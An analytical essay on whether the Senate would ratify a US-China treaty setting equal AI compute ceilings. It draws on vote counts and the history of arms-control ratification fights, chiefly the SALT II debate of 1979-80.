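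With all 100 senators voting, 67 are needed to approve a treaty and 34 can block it:

| Democrats voting yes | Republicans needed | Share of the 44 Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 11 | 25% |
| 51 (five defect) | 16 | 36% |
| 46 (ten defect) | 21 | 48% |

In the outgoing Senate, a treaty backed by every Democrat would have needed 20 Republican votes. Trump would do better to wait for the new Senate in January, when it would need fewer. Obama faced the opposite situation in late 2010, when Republicans were about to gain six seats, so he pushed for a vote on New START before the new senators arrived.

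Absences can also matter. A treaty with 66 votes in favour and 34 against fails, but if one opponent is absent, it passes by 66 to 33.

Unanimous Democratic support is far from certain. Seventeen Democrats signed a letter asking Trump to negotiate with Xi, but that does not commit them to vote for parity. Several incoming Democrats are moderates from Republican-leaning states, including Adam Hamilton of Kansas and James Talarico of Texas. Opponents would accuse them of helping China, though Hamilton and Talarico do not have to face voters again until 2032. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz found that Democrats have very reliably supported Republican presidents' arms treaties, but those treaties did not threaten investment in data centres.

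A congressional-executive agreement would be much easier to pass in this Congress. With 56 Democrats in favour, the president would need only four Republicans to end debate in the Senate. Democrats will also have at least 259 of the 435 House seats. Hakeem Jeffries will replace Mike Johnson as speaker, so Johnson's opposition to a moratorium on AI matters less than it did before the election.

### What past votes suggest

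The table shows final Senate votes on six arms treaties since 1987 and on the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a human rights treaty.

| Treaty and year of vote | President seeking approval | Yes–no | What the United States would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1988 | Reagan (R) | 93–5 | About 850 missiles; the Soviet Union gave up about 1,850 |
| START I, 1992 | George H. W. Bush (R) | 93–6 | Many long-range nuclear weapons, as did the other side |
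| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Clinton (D) | 74–26 | Chemical weapons, most of them already due for destruction |
| Test ban, 1999 | Clinton (D) | 48–51 (rejected) | Nuclear tests, which it had already suspended |
| Moscow Treaty, 2003 | George W. Bush (R) | No votes against | Warheads it already planned to withdraw |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (D) | 71–26 | Deployed warheads above 1,550; the old limit was 2,200 |
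| Disability convention, 2012 | Obama (D) | 61–38 (rejected) | Very little, since American law already met most of its standards |

Military leaders backed all six arms treaties, including the test ban that failed, so their support does not explain the results. A week before the test ban vote, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and several predecessors joined Clinton at a White House rally for it, according to the Arms Control Association. Their support may still be necessary, because no arms treaty in the table reached a vote without it. If generals testified that equal compute would take away their advantage over China, the president would have to seek approval over their opposition, which none of these presidents tried.

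How much the United States had to give up explains little more. The INF Treaty required it to destroy an entire class of missiles and passed easily, while the disability convention required almost nothing and fell five votes short. According to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999), many Republicans who rejected the test ban still wanted the country to continue its own moratorium on testing. They accepted the restraint but did not want this treaty to make it binding. A senator could similarly accept a voluntary slowdown by American labs but vote against a treaty that required one.

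The other side's concessions seem to matter more. The Soviet Union destroyed over twice as many missiles as the United States under the INF Treaty. Under New START, only the United States had to cut its deployed missiles and bombers, because Russia was already below the limit of 700. Most Republicans opposed that treaty. Equal compute ceilings of 5 units would be even more lopsided, because the United States would have to remove 4 units while China could build 4.

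The president's party fits the results best. The treaties that the three Republican presidents submitted all won at least 93% of the votes cast, while those that Democratic presidents submitted won between 48% and 74%. Growing hostility to treaties cannot fully explain this pattern, because no senator voted against the Moscow Treaty, which came between the test ban and New START.

Seven votes are too few to settle the matter, however. Kreps and colleagues found no such difference between the parties in the longer record of treaties with Moscow. A Democratic president can also win a unanimous vote when little is at stake. In May 1997, three weeks after 26 Republicans voted against the Chemical Weapons Convention, all 100 senators approved Clinton's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997), which adjusted limits on conventional forces in Europe.

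### Polarisation and the eleventh Republican

Republicans have become less willing to support a Democratic president's treaties, though not steadily. In 1997, 53% of Republican senators who voted supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, based on party totals in the National Center for Public Policy Research's *How Each Senator Voted on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997). The share was about 7% for the test ban, 33% for New START and 17% for the disability convention. New START reached 33% only after months of bargaining over nuclear modernisation, and with the support of Republican foreign policy veterans such as Henry Kissinger and Condoleezza Rice. After the vote, Physics Today quoted the arms control analysts Nikolai Sokov and Miles Pomper, who concluded that arms control was now "fair game in domestic politics" and that foreign policy elites no longer controlled it.

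If the 44 Republicans of 2027 split as their predecessors did on these four treaties, the results would be:

| Republicans vote as they did on | Republican yes votes | Total with all 56 Democrats | Total if five Democrats defect | Total if ten defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 23 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| New START | 15 | 71 | 66 | 61 |
| Disability convention | 8 | 64 | 59 | 54 |
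| Test ban | 3 | 59 | 54 | 49 |

A treaty as popular with Republicans as New START would pass if every Democrat voted for it and fail by one vote if five of them defected. Trump should do better among Republicans than Clinton or Obama did because he is one. But he would be asking them for much more than Obama did with New START, since none of these earlier treaties threatened the revenue of the country's largest companies.

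If all 100 senators were ranked from most to least willing to approve a treaty, the result would depend on the 67th, the pivotal senator. Three Republicans missed the vote on New START, so the treaty needed only 65 votes. All 58 members of the Democratic caucus voted yes, which made the seventh most willing Republican pivotal. In 2027, the pivotal senator would be the eleventh most willing Republican if every Democrat voted yes.

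Of the thirteen Republicans who voted for New START in 2010, only Lisa Murkowski of Alaska will still be in the Senate. Democrats won the seat of the only other one left, Susan Collins of Maine, in November. Murkowski is a plausible first vote because she often crosses party lines. She endorsed Democrats for the House in 2022 and 2024 and for governor of Alaska in October 2026. The other ten votes would have to come from Republicans who opposed New START or joined the Senate after the vote. Mike Crapo of Idaho, who voted against the treaty and has since sponsored chip legislation, is closer to the typical Republican than Murkowski.

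No senator has yet voted on a compute ratio, so the pivotal senator's position has to be inferred from Senate Republicans' support for the chip bills. That senator, the eleventh most willing Republican, probably wants to keep both the export controls and a clear American lead, and would reject equal ceilings low enough to remove American chips. Limits on research compute would have a better chance, especially if Trump asked for them and intelligence officials testified that they could catch China cheating.

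Reactions to equal ceilings of 9 or more are harder to predict. The senator might accept them as a formality as long as export controls stayed in place. But the text before the Senate would give China the right to as much compute as the United States, and opponents could quote that provision in every hearing.

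## The charge that SALT II conceded Soviet superiority

In June 1979 President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, which set the same overall limit on each country's long-range nuclear forces. American television showed *The SALT Syndrome*, a film attacking the treaty, more than 500 times that year and afterwards. A speaker in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979) warns that the treaty will "concede superiority to the Russians". Critics made this charge even though the limits were equal, and a treaty with equal compute ceilings would face a similar one.

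### SALT I and the demand for equality

The argument began with SALT I, the 1972 freeze on missile launchers, which left the Soviet Union with more of them. Van Cleave (1972), in *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*, put the Soviet allowance at over 1,600 launchers on land and 740 on submarines, a total of at least 2,340. The United States had 1,710. Van Cleave, who had advised the American negotiators, told senators that the two countries had about the same number of land-based launchers when talks began in 1969. A freeze in 1969 would have preserved an American advantage.

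Officials replied that SALT I only recognised a Soviet lead that already existed. Van Cleave thought Congress would do worse than recognise that lead if it approved the agreement, "codifying it as the law of the land". Opponents of a compute treaty could make the same argument against equal ceilings of 9 units, which would give China a legal right to parity long before it had the chips to reach it.

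Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, turned this discontent into a standard for the next agreement. His amendment, which the Senate adopted by 56 votes to 35 in September 1972, asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not leave the country with "levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". It was only a request, but it was hard to vote against. The analyst Michael Krepon argues in *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) that it made Jackson the judge of the next treaty.

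Jackson explained equality in several ways during the debate. On 3 August he asked what was wrong with having "the same number of land-based ICBMs [intercontinental ballistic missiles] and sea-based missiles". By 14 August he wanted equal numbers of launchers "taking account of throw weight differentials". Throw weight is the weight a missile can carry towards its target, and Soviet missiles could carry much more. In September he added long-range bombers, of which the United States had far more. None of these measures appeared in the amendment, so a president could comply with its wording and still fall short of equality by one of Jackson's measures.

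### What SALT II limited

SALT II set one limit on the combined total of land-based missile launchers, submarine missile launchers and heavy bombers, and lower limits on missiles with several warheads that could each hit a separate target. The table compares the main limits with the forces each government declared at signature, as recorded in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. The heavy missile count comes from a June 1979 news report in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers.

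| What the treaty counted | Limit for each side | United States had | Soviet Union had |
|---|---|---|---|
| All missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| Launchers of multiple-warhead missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| Launchers of multiple-warhead missiles | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| Launchers of multiple-warhead missiles on land | 820 | 550 | 608 |
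| Heavy land-based missiles | No new launchers | 0 | 308 |

The treaty set equal totals, and reaching them would have required the Soviet Union to remove 254 launchers or bombers and the United States 33. In the Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* (1979), a collection of quotations from both sides, the strategist Edward Luttwak dismissed the weapons Moscow would give up as primitive missiles and decrepit bombers from the 1950s.

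Each country could choose its own mixture of weapons within the total. This made agreement easier, but it also guaranteed that critics would find something to object to. If two countries have equal totals and one has 400 more bombers, the other must have 400 more missiles. American critics could therefore argue that the treaty was unfair by counting only the missiles.

Heavy missiles were a harder problem because the treaty's limits on them were unequal. It banned new fixed launchers and the conversion of existing ones for heavy missiles, so the Soviet Union could keep its 308 and the United States could not build any. The two sides had also struggled to define "heavy". According to the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979), American negotiators had proposed a dividing line of 79 cubic metres for SALT I, but Soviet negotiators refused, saying that both sides knew the difference.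 Two years later the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-19, a supposedly light missile over 60% larger than the one it replaced. SALT II defined a heavy missile as one heavier than the heaviest light missile then deployed, which was the SS-19.

### The case against equal totals

At a Senate hearing in July 1979, Jackson told Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, that a team of giants and a team of dwarfs could have equal numbers of players without being equal. Brown answered that the teams would not be unequal if the dwarfs were "just as strong and agile and able". Kaiser (1979) reported the exchange in the *Washington Post* article *Brown Defends SALT II Before Its Critics on Senate Panel*.

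Lieutenant General Edward Rowny gave the numbers behind Jackson's complaint. He had spent six years on the American negotiating team and retired in June 1979 because he could not support the treaty. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, he argued that the negotiators had limited the wrong thing, because "launchers don't kill" but warheads do. Rowny put the Soviet advantage at 3 to 1 in warheads on land-based missiles (about 6,000 to 2,000) and 3½ to 1 in throw-weight.

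His figures roughly match those calculated from the treaty's limits. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, could carry ten warheads, and the SS-19 could carry six. If the Soviet Union filled its allowance of 820 multiple-warhead missiles with 308 SS-18s and 512 SS-19s, those missiles would carry 6,152 warheads. The American land-based force had 550 missiles with three warheads each and 504 with one, for a total of 2,154 warheads.

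But much of this gap came from American choices rather than the treaty's terms. The treaty also allowed the United States 820 multiple-warhead missiles on land. Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence who had helped negotiate SALT I, treated the agreement as 820 to 550 because the United States would still have only 550 in 1985, when its next missile, the MX, would not be ready. Chinese negotiators could make the same complaint about equal compute ceilings if Huawei could not make enough chips to reach them.

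Nitze objected most strongly to the SS-18. He told Lindsay (1979) in *Two Views on SALT* that the Soviet Union was allowed about 300 very large missiles, each with seven times the power of America's largest multiple-warhead missile, while "we are permitted none". He wanted equal numbers, as close to zero as Moscow would accept. Carter's officials said Moscow had refused deeper cuts (*Soviets rejected bigger cuts, say treaty advocates*, Papers Past).

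Nitze belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, a bipartisan group of national security veterans who thought the United States was falling behind. Ronald Reagan, also a member, told radio listeners about its warnings of a "Soviet drive for dominance" and of future choices "between war & surrender". Carter met the committee in August 1977 and wrote in his diary that its members had insinuated the country was "on the verge of catastrophe, inferior to the Soviets". These details come from *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*.

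The critics also objected that the treaty left out the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that might have been able to reach the United States. Brezhnev promised Carter in writing not to give it the range to reach American territory, including by in-flight refuelling. He also confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year. At that rate, the Soviet Union could still have built about 195 more by the time the treaty expired in December 1985, which was more than the 156 heavy bombers it had when the treaty was signed. Brown replied that the treaty also left out American nuclear weapons based in Europe, as part of the same series of compromises.

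This omission was likely to last. The United States would find it very difficult in later talks to count an aircraft it had already agreed not to count, according to Croker (2012), a republished Cold War study of the Backfire negotiations. An exemption for military data centres, or for chips rented abroad, could become permanent in the same way.

### From throw-weight to coercion

Critics needed to show why a lead in throw-weight mattered when both countries already had enough weapons to destroy each other. Nitze had the most developed answer. He argued that heavy missiles would let the Soviet Union destroy American missiles in their silos, leaving an American president with no sensible way to retaliate. Soviet leaders would know this, he argued, and could get their way without firing anything.

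His first claim was plausible. A heavier missile can carry more warheads, or larger ones. A common measure of a warhead's power against a silo is

K = Y^(2/3) / d²

where Y is its explosive yield and d is how far it typically lands from the target. Eight times the yield makes K four times as large, but so does halving the miss distance. Throw-weight was therefore only part of the danger. Rowny said that American planners had worried less about Soviet warheads while their own missiles were more accurate, until the Soviet Union caught up.

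Nitze predicted that a surprise attack would destroy about 90% of America's land-based missiles and use about 35% of the Soviet Union's land-based warheads. By Rowny's figure of 6,000 warheads, the attack would use 2,100, or about two for each of America's 1,054 silos. To destroy 90% of the missiles, each warhead would need about a 68% chance of success, assuming that one failure did not make another more likely. If each had a 50% chance, about 264 missiles would survive instead of 105. Nobody had ever launched such an attack. The first explosion at a silo might disable the second warhead, and the United States might launch its missiles before the warheads arrived. Soviet planners could not have been sure of achieving the result Nitze predicted, but they might have come close to it.

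People who rejected Nitze's conclusions accepted much of this. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote in 1978 that the vulnerability of Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, was "unpleasantly real". He expected the Minuteman missiles to stop being a secure retaliatory force within five years, but he thought the Soviet first strikes that Nitze described were "highly implausible".

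Under the SALT II limit of ten warheads on each SS-18, 308 Soviet missiles could still carry 3,080 warheads, nearly three for every American silo, so the limit would not have protected the silos. It mattered more for a possible remedy, in which the United States would move its missiles secretly among many shelters. If there were 5,000 shelters and an attacker needed two accurate warheads for each, it would need 10,000 warheads. Brown estimated that under the treaty the Soviet Union could have 6,000 warheads accurate enough to threaten silos by 1985, and that without the treaty it could have 10,000. The treaty's limits could therefore have made the shelters useful, although Nitze feared that its ban on new fixed launchers would prevent the United States from building them.

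Nitze's next claim, that the United States could not retaliate sensibly, is much weaker. He estimated that 65% of American submarine missiles and half of American bombers would survive. The submarines had 496 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles. If each missile carried seven warheads, the surviving missiles would have carried more than 2,200 warheads. Nitze did not deny that they could devastate the Soviet Union, but he argued that the president would not order the attack because the Soviet Union would then destroy American cities with the missiles it had kept.

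The military problem was real. The Pentagon's official history, from the OSD Historical Office, records James Schlesinger, an earlier defence secretary, arguing that American submarine missiles were almost useless against Soviet silos. But a president could have attacked air bases or army units instead of silos or cities, and Carter's staff worked on limited nuclear options partly to avoid the choice Nitze described. A Soviet leader considering such a strike would also have had to assume that a president would surrender after some 2,000 nuclear warheads had hit the United States, even though fallout alone could have killed millions of Americans.

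Nitze thought Soviet civil defence could make the risk bearable. At a meeting with Carter in 1976, he cited a calculation that by the mid-1980s American retaliation might kill only 4.5% of the Soviet population, or about 12 million people. Brown and Cyrus Vance, who became Carter's secretary of state, said Nitze had relied on worst-case assumptions about civil defence and American targeting. In a later argument about which country would lose 70 million people and which 100 million, Brown saw little point in distinguishing between catastrophes of that size.

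The last part of the argument was political. Nitze believed that the Soviet Union had backed down in the Cuban Missile Crisis because the United States was stronger, and that the United States would back down in the next crisis. His argument required only that Soviet leaders believe an American president would fear a nuclear war more than they did, even if they did not want one. The political scientist Robert Jervis replied in 1980 that an advantage in missiles would bring political gains only if both sides kept a war away from their cities, and neither could be confident of that. Nitze answered that Soviet leaders thought differently about nuclear war, a claim nobody could verify by counting missiles.

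### Carter's defence of the treaty

Brown told the Senate that each country had some advantages under SALT II and that these advantages balanced out. When the treaty was signed, the United States had 573 heavy bombers to the Soviet Union's 156, and 496 submarine launchers for multiple-warhead missiles to the Soviet Union's 144. With seven warheads on each of these missiles, American submarines could carry about 3,500 warheads and Soviet submarines about 1,000. Submarines at sea were also much harder to destroy than missiles in silos.

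This reply did not satisfy Jackson, who wanted equality in throw-weight, but it answered the broader charge of Soviet superiority. Some supporters went further and argued that small advantages hardly mattered. *SALT II in America's Best Defense Interests* describes even ten or twenty nuclear explosions as an unprecedented calamity for any modern society. That argument would be less persuasive for AI, because there is no obvious point at which more compute becomes useless.

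Carter's officials also compared the treaty with what the Soviet Union might build without it. Brown predicted 9,500 Soviet warheads by 1985 with SALT II and 13,000 to 18,000 without it. Vance expected 3,000 launchers and bombers without the treaty, compared with 2,250 under it. In a speech quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the administration argued that "none of the challenges we face would be less without the treaty". Senator Gary Hart, a supporter, challenged the critics to explain how rejecting the treaty would reduce the Soviet threat, but according to Kaiser, they declined.

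Outside the hearing, critics did argue that the treaty would do little to limit Soviet forces. Nitze told Lindsay that the Soviet weapons programme would probably be about the same whether or not the Senate approved it. The defence analyst John Lehman thought the main difference without the treaty would be that the Soviet Union kept 200 to 300 old missiles. He expected it to have no more than 900 land-based multiple-warhead missiles, only 80 above the treaty's limit, while George Seignious, the head of the arms control agency, expected more than 1,100. Van Cleave had raised a similar doubt in 1972, when he noticed that officials' forecasts of Soviet missile building had risen sharply once they had SALT I to defend.

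A president seeking equal compute ceilings could not easily copy Carter's argument that without SALT II the Soviet Union would move further ahead in launchers. Without a compute treaty, the American lead would probably continue to widen. The president would have to persuade senators that uncontrolled AI was more dangerous than losing the lead, whereas Carter could defend his treaty even to senators who cared only about the military balance.

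### What later evidence showed

*The Nitze Scenario*, a biography of Nitze, supports his assessment of the SS-18. It concludes that the missiles gave the Soviet Union a first-strike capability it could exploit in crises. But this capability was against American silos, and American submarines could still have retaliated.

The evidence for coercion is weaker. Nitze regarded the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 as the kind of risk that Soviet leaders would take once they felt stronger. His biographer finds it more plausible that Brezhnev acted from desperation, because he feared that a government friendly to the United States would take power on the Soviet border and because NATO's decision to deploy new missiles in Europe had convinced him that better relations were finished. Nobody can prove that he would have held back if the United States had still had nuclear superiority.

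In 1983 a commission appointed by Reagan and chaired by Brent Scowcroft recommended putting the new MX missile in existing Minuteman silos, which Nitze had considered fatally exposed. The commission judged American forces as a whole, and an attacker would have struggled to destroy silos, bombers and submarines at the same time. Soviet heavy missiles remained a threat through the 1980s, but no American president surrendered to a Soviet ultimatum.

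Nitze was therefore largely right that the silos were becoming vulnerable and probably wrong about what Moscow could gain from it. The forecasts by Carter's officials are harder to judge. Although the United States never ratified SALT II, it kept to the treaty's limits until they would have expired, so nobody found out how many weapons the Soviet Union would have built without them.

### Choosing the measure

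Most of the numbers in the SALT II debate were accurate enough, and people disagreed mainly about which ones defined equality. Supporters had to show that the overall balance was fair by weighing bombers, submarines, warheads and accuracy together. Opponents needed only one important measure on which the United States was behind, and they could switch to another if the administration corrected that one.

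The Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1978) noticed this during the negotiations. It called some objections "insatiable" because they concerned things that no proposed treaty could limit. It also noted that people complained about throw-weight even though hawks had generally accepted Carter's March 1977 opening proposal, which would not have removed the Soviet advantage either.

Jackson and Nitze had both raised throw-weight in 1972, and heavy missiles did threaten American silos, so it would be unfair to say the critics invented their standards to defeat Carter. The Soviet Union chose convenient measures too. In the SALT I talks, according to Van Cleave, it wanted to count American nuclear forces based near its borders but not its own comparable forces.

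Compute has at least as many possible measures. Suppose both countries accepted equal ceilings of 5 units, measured by peak operations per second, and both eventually filled them. American opponents could object on any of these grounds:

| Measure | Possible objection | Closest SALT II dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | China would have more chips, because each of its chips is weaker | Number of launchers |
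| Chip quality | The limit ignores memory, so China could choose chips that run finished models better | Warheads and accuracy |
| Electricity | China generates more than twice as much electricity and could expand faster if the treaty ended | Throw-weight |
| Research use | If China used 60% of its compute for research and the United States 20%, China would lead 3 to 1 | Warheads able to destroy silos |
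| Military use | If Chinese forces used 20% of their country's compute and American forces 5%, China would lead 4 to 1 | Backfire |

The percentages are invented, but the objections are realistic. China's share of the world's AI chips is already larger than its share of compute. Electricity resembles throw-weight because both let a country add capability later. A dispute over military use would resemble the Backfire dispute because inspectors can count equipment more easily than they can confirm how its owner will use it.

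An administration could answer each objection. It could point out that a larger number of weak chips is a disadvantage, or that American forces could take a larger share of the country's compute. But like Brown, it would have to explain why several inequalities added up to a fair agreement.

A treaty that narrowed the American lead without ending it would give opponents fewer grounds for attack than equality would, but it would still leave some. If the United States had 9 units and China had 3, each country would have 1.8 units for research under the shares in the table. American forces would have 0.45 units and Chinese forces 0.6, so an opponent could still say that a treaty with a 3 to 1 American lead had conceded military superiority to China. On these assumptions, the United States would need a lead of more than 4 to 1 to stay ahead in military compute.

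## How the SALT II ratification fight was lost

The Senate never voted on SALT II. President Carter sent it to the senators on 22 June 1979, four days after signing it. On 3 January 1980 he asked them to delay their debate because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. Some participants thought the invasion had killed the treaty, while others thought the Senate would have rejected it anyway. This disagreement matters for a compute agreement because a president can try to win over senators but has very little control over whether a rival invades a third country.

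### The summer hearings

Carter started with the support of about half the Senate. Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*, from the spring of 1979, reported that Alan Cranston, the Democratic whip, counted 40 senators strongly for the treaty, 10 leaning towards it, 20 undecided, 10 likely to vote against it and 20 firmly opposed. To reach the 67 votes needed for ratification, Carter had to keep all 50 friendly senators and win 17 of the 20 undecided ones, while his opponents needed only four of them. John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat, thought 30 or 35 senators were undecided.

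Glenn himself favoured the treaty but was unsure it could be verified, because the CIA had just lost the bases in Iran from which it monitored Soviet missile tests. Senators grew less worried about verification after the hearings opened in July. *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate* (Marsh, 1979) reported that even Barry Goldwater, an Arizona Republican who still intended to vote no, now thought the United States could verify the treaty. In October the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the treaty would make Soviet forces easier to monitor, according to the White House (1979).

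Senators then turned to defence spending. Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whose vote both sides wanted, told the Armed Services Committee that his support depended on real growth of 4–5% in the defence budget. Carter had promised 3%, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff testified that inflation had reduced the actual increases to well below that.

Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated SALT I, made the same demand in testimony on 31 July and 2 August. He wanted Carter to submit a larger defence programme and Congress to authorise it before the Senate voted on the treaty. He also wanted the Senate to vote every other year on whether Soviet conduct around the world justified continuing arms talks. If Carter refused, Kissinger would urge senators to vote no. He asked for no change to the treaty's text, so Carter could meet his demands without renegotiating with Moscow. The Joint Chiefs recommended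 5% growth in defence spending, which would have added more than $6 billion to the planned $122.7 billion. One of Carter's aides said, "We'll work out the dollars if that will get the treaty."

After a month of testimony, Time magazine wrote that the treaty's chances had improved. But Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, had announced in July that he would work to defeat it unless Carter and the Soviet Union agreed to changes (The Press' *'No' to S.A.L.T* (1979)).

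In September, news of a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba set the treaty back. The brigade gave senators a reason to doubt Soviet intentions when Carter was asking them to accept Soviet promises, even though SALT II did not limit troops and a brigade could not threaten American missile silos. The historian Matthew Oyos thinks it hurt the treaty's prospects only for a time. NZPA-Reuter reported in *Troops row still a threat to S.A.L.T* that the dispute still threatened ratification in October, when the Foreign Relations Committee finished examining the treaty.

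### Two committees

The Foreign Relations Committee began considering amendments on 15 October. The administration most feared "killer amendments", which would force it to reopen negotiations with Moscow. FAS's *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979) reports that the administration had lined up eight of the committee's 15 members to oppose them. On 25 October the committee rejected two of Glenn's proposals on verification. One of them, which would have required the Soviet Union to announce intercontinental missile tests within its own borders, lost by 10 votes to 5.

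Robert Byrd, the Democratic majority leader, endorsed the treaty at about the same time. *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd* (Guidry, 1979) reports that Carter had assured Byrd in writing that he would press ahead with new weapons, including cruise missiles and the MX missile. Even so, a Senate source told Guidry that the full Senate vote was "too close to call".

In November the committee approved the treaty 9 to 6, but the same 60% share of the full Senate would have fallen seven votes short of ratification. The committee's report also attached conditions. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980) describes one that required Moscow to agree explicitly that Brezhnev's promises about the Backfire bomber were legally binding. The committee rejected a proposal to count each Backfire as three-quarters of a launcher and each American FB-111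 bomber as half.

Some supporters of arms control also objected. George McGovern, a South Dakota Democrat, complained that by the time SALT II expired, both countries would have more than tripled their nuclear warheads since before the SALT talks. He said he would vote for the treaty only if the Senate demanded real reductions in the next one. The committee unanimously adopted a declaration asking for limits that fell every year.

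The Armed Services Committee had no formal role in approving treaties and had planned only to hold hearings. But its staff drafted a report that sharply criticised SALT II, and the treaty's opponents leaked it in late November. The committee later voted 10 to 0 to issue a report, with seven members voting "present". Ten of its 17 members sat on the Democratic side, so at least three of those ten must have voted for it. Rowny, the general who had retired from the negotiating team in protest, recalled that the report listed more than a dozen serious errors that senators wanted corrected.

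The committee was less united than its 10 to 0 vote suggests. According to Croker, the seven members who voted "present" thought the committee should not issue a judgement on the treaty. They included Carl Levin of Michigan, who supported SALT II, and Nunn, whom colleagues considered neutral.

### The nineteen senators and Afghanistan

The Washington Post's *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year* (1979) reported on 2 December that the crisis in Iran and a crowded calendar would probably delay the floor debate until January. The final vote might then come during the presidential primaries, in which Baker was campaigning against the treaty. Both sides expected the delay to help the opponents.

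In December nineteen senators, eleven Republicans and eight Democrats, wrote to Carter about the treaty. According to his reply, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* (Carter, 1979), they had praised his statements on the five-year defence programme but had concerns about the treaty's terms, the military balance and Soviet-American relations. Carter offered to begin meeting with them soon and said he was confident of finding "common ground".

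Cranston had counted 30 senators as opposed or likely to be opposed. If all of them voted no, Carter could lose only three of the other 70. The nineteen who signed the letter included Nunn and several others who had not committed themselves, so they were threatening the treaty but also inviting Carter to bargain.

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan before the bargaining had got far. On 3 January Carter asked Byrd to delay the debate. The White House (1980) said that ratification was still in the national interest but that the invasion had made considering the treaty "inappropriate at this time". Senate Democratic leaders had reportedly urged Carter to make the request so that Republicans could not claim to have forced him to withdraw the treaty. The treaty stayed on the Senate's calendar, and Reagan, then a presidential candidate, said the invasion had given Carter a convenient way to avoid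 defeat (Mohr, 1980, *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway*).

### The fall in public support

Public support for the treaty had collapsed months before the invasion. Platt (1982), in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*, a RAND paper, reports these results from NBC News and the Associated Press:

| 1979 poll | In favour | Opposed | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 72% | 19% | 8% |
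| July | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| September | 43% | 50% | 7% |

Most of the fall came between April and July, before the dispute over Cuba. Gallup found a similar decline among people it considered informed about the treaty. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 3 to 1 in March and by about 5 to 3 in June, but the two groups were about equal by September. They were still equal in March 1980, so the invasion seems to have barely changed their views of the treaty.

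Most Americans still supported arms control in general. In Harris polls from 1977 to 1979, between 67% and 80% supported a SALT agreement in principle. But many knew little about the one Carter was negotiating. In a January 1979 poll, a substantial majority did not know which countries were taking part in the talks. Early support was therefore a poor predictor of how people would react once they heard the arguments over the treaty's terms.

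Americans had also become less satisfied with equality. In July 1978, more people thought the United States needed to be as strong as the Soviet Union than thought it had to be stronger. By October 1979, 49% thought it had to be stronger and 43% thought equal strength was enough. This shift would have made it harder to win support for a treaty that set equal totals, even if nobody had criticised its details.

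### Could SALT II have passed?

Rowny recalled that Carter had about 55 votes and that the treaty had been "dead in the water" for months before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. He had advised the committee's Republicans and campaigned against the treaty, so he was well informed but not impartial. But Mohr also reported in the *New York Times* that informal polls of uncommitted senators had shown a serious possibility of defeat even before the crises in Iran and Afghanistan.

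Croker also wrote at the time that Carter asked for the delay because he lacked the votes, not because of the invasion of Afghanistan. But Croker's explanation of Carter's motive deserves little weight, because he wrongly dated the request to shortly after the committee's November vote. Carter made it after the invasion.

Byrd's endorsement and the committee's approval suggest that the treaty was recovering. In December FAS, which wanted deeper arms cuts, predicted that the administration would have enough votes to block amendments but not the two-thirds it needed for approval. FAS expected Carter to resolve this by accepting a few amendments that Moscow could tolerate, and concluded that the treaty would "likely pass, if slightly changed". The nineteen senators' praise for the defence programme also suggests that Carter was beginning to satisfy Nunn and others on spending.

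A count of 55 in December does not rule this out. The administration had told senators it did not expect them to commit early, and Byrd said some would not reveal their position until they voted. A senator who wanted more money for missiles also had good reason to stay undecided. Carter needed 12 more votes by Rowny's count, and he was still bargaining for them.

Platt blames Carter's political management more than the treaty's terms or Soviet behaviour. In 1977 the Senate confirmed Paul Warnke as chief negotiator by only 58 to 40, and the votes against him were six more than opponents would need to block a treaty. The administration then failed to consult Baker for about six months while it changed its negotiating position, and Carter campaigned for Baker's opponent in 1978. When Glenn asked for a simple table showing how well the United States could verify each limit, officials took about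 eight months to provide it. Treating senators better might have won some votes, but Platt concedes that Baker, who wanted to be president, might have opposed the treaty anyway.

The delay in negotiations probably did more damage. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, said in 1981 that the Senate would probably have approved SALT II if the negotiators had finished 8 to 12 months earlier. The vote would then have come before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the primaries. Public support might still have fallen, since opponents would presumably have started their main campaign earlier too.

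No contemporary count gave Carter the necessary 67 votes at any point in 1979, so the invasion of Afghanistan did not take away a victory he had already secured. By the first week of January 1980, there was wide agreement that the Senate would reject the treaty if it voted soon. Nobody can know whether Carter would have won the missing votes without the invasion. The treaty would probably have failed as signed, but it had a fair chance with more defence spending and some added conditions until the invasion ended that chance.

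### Keeping to an unratified treaty

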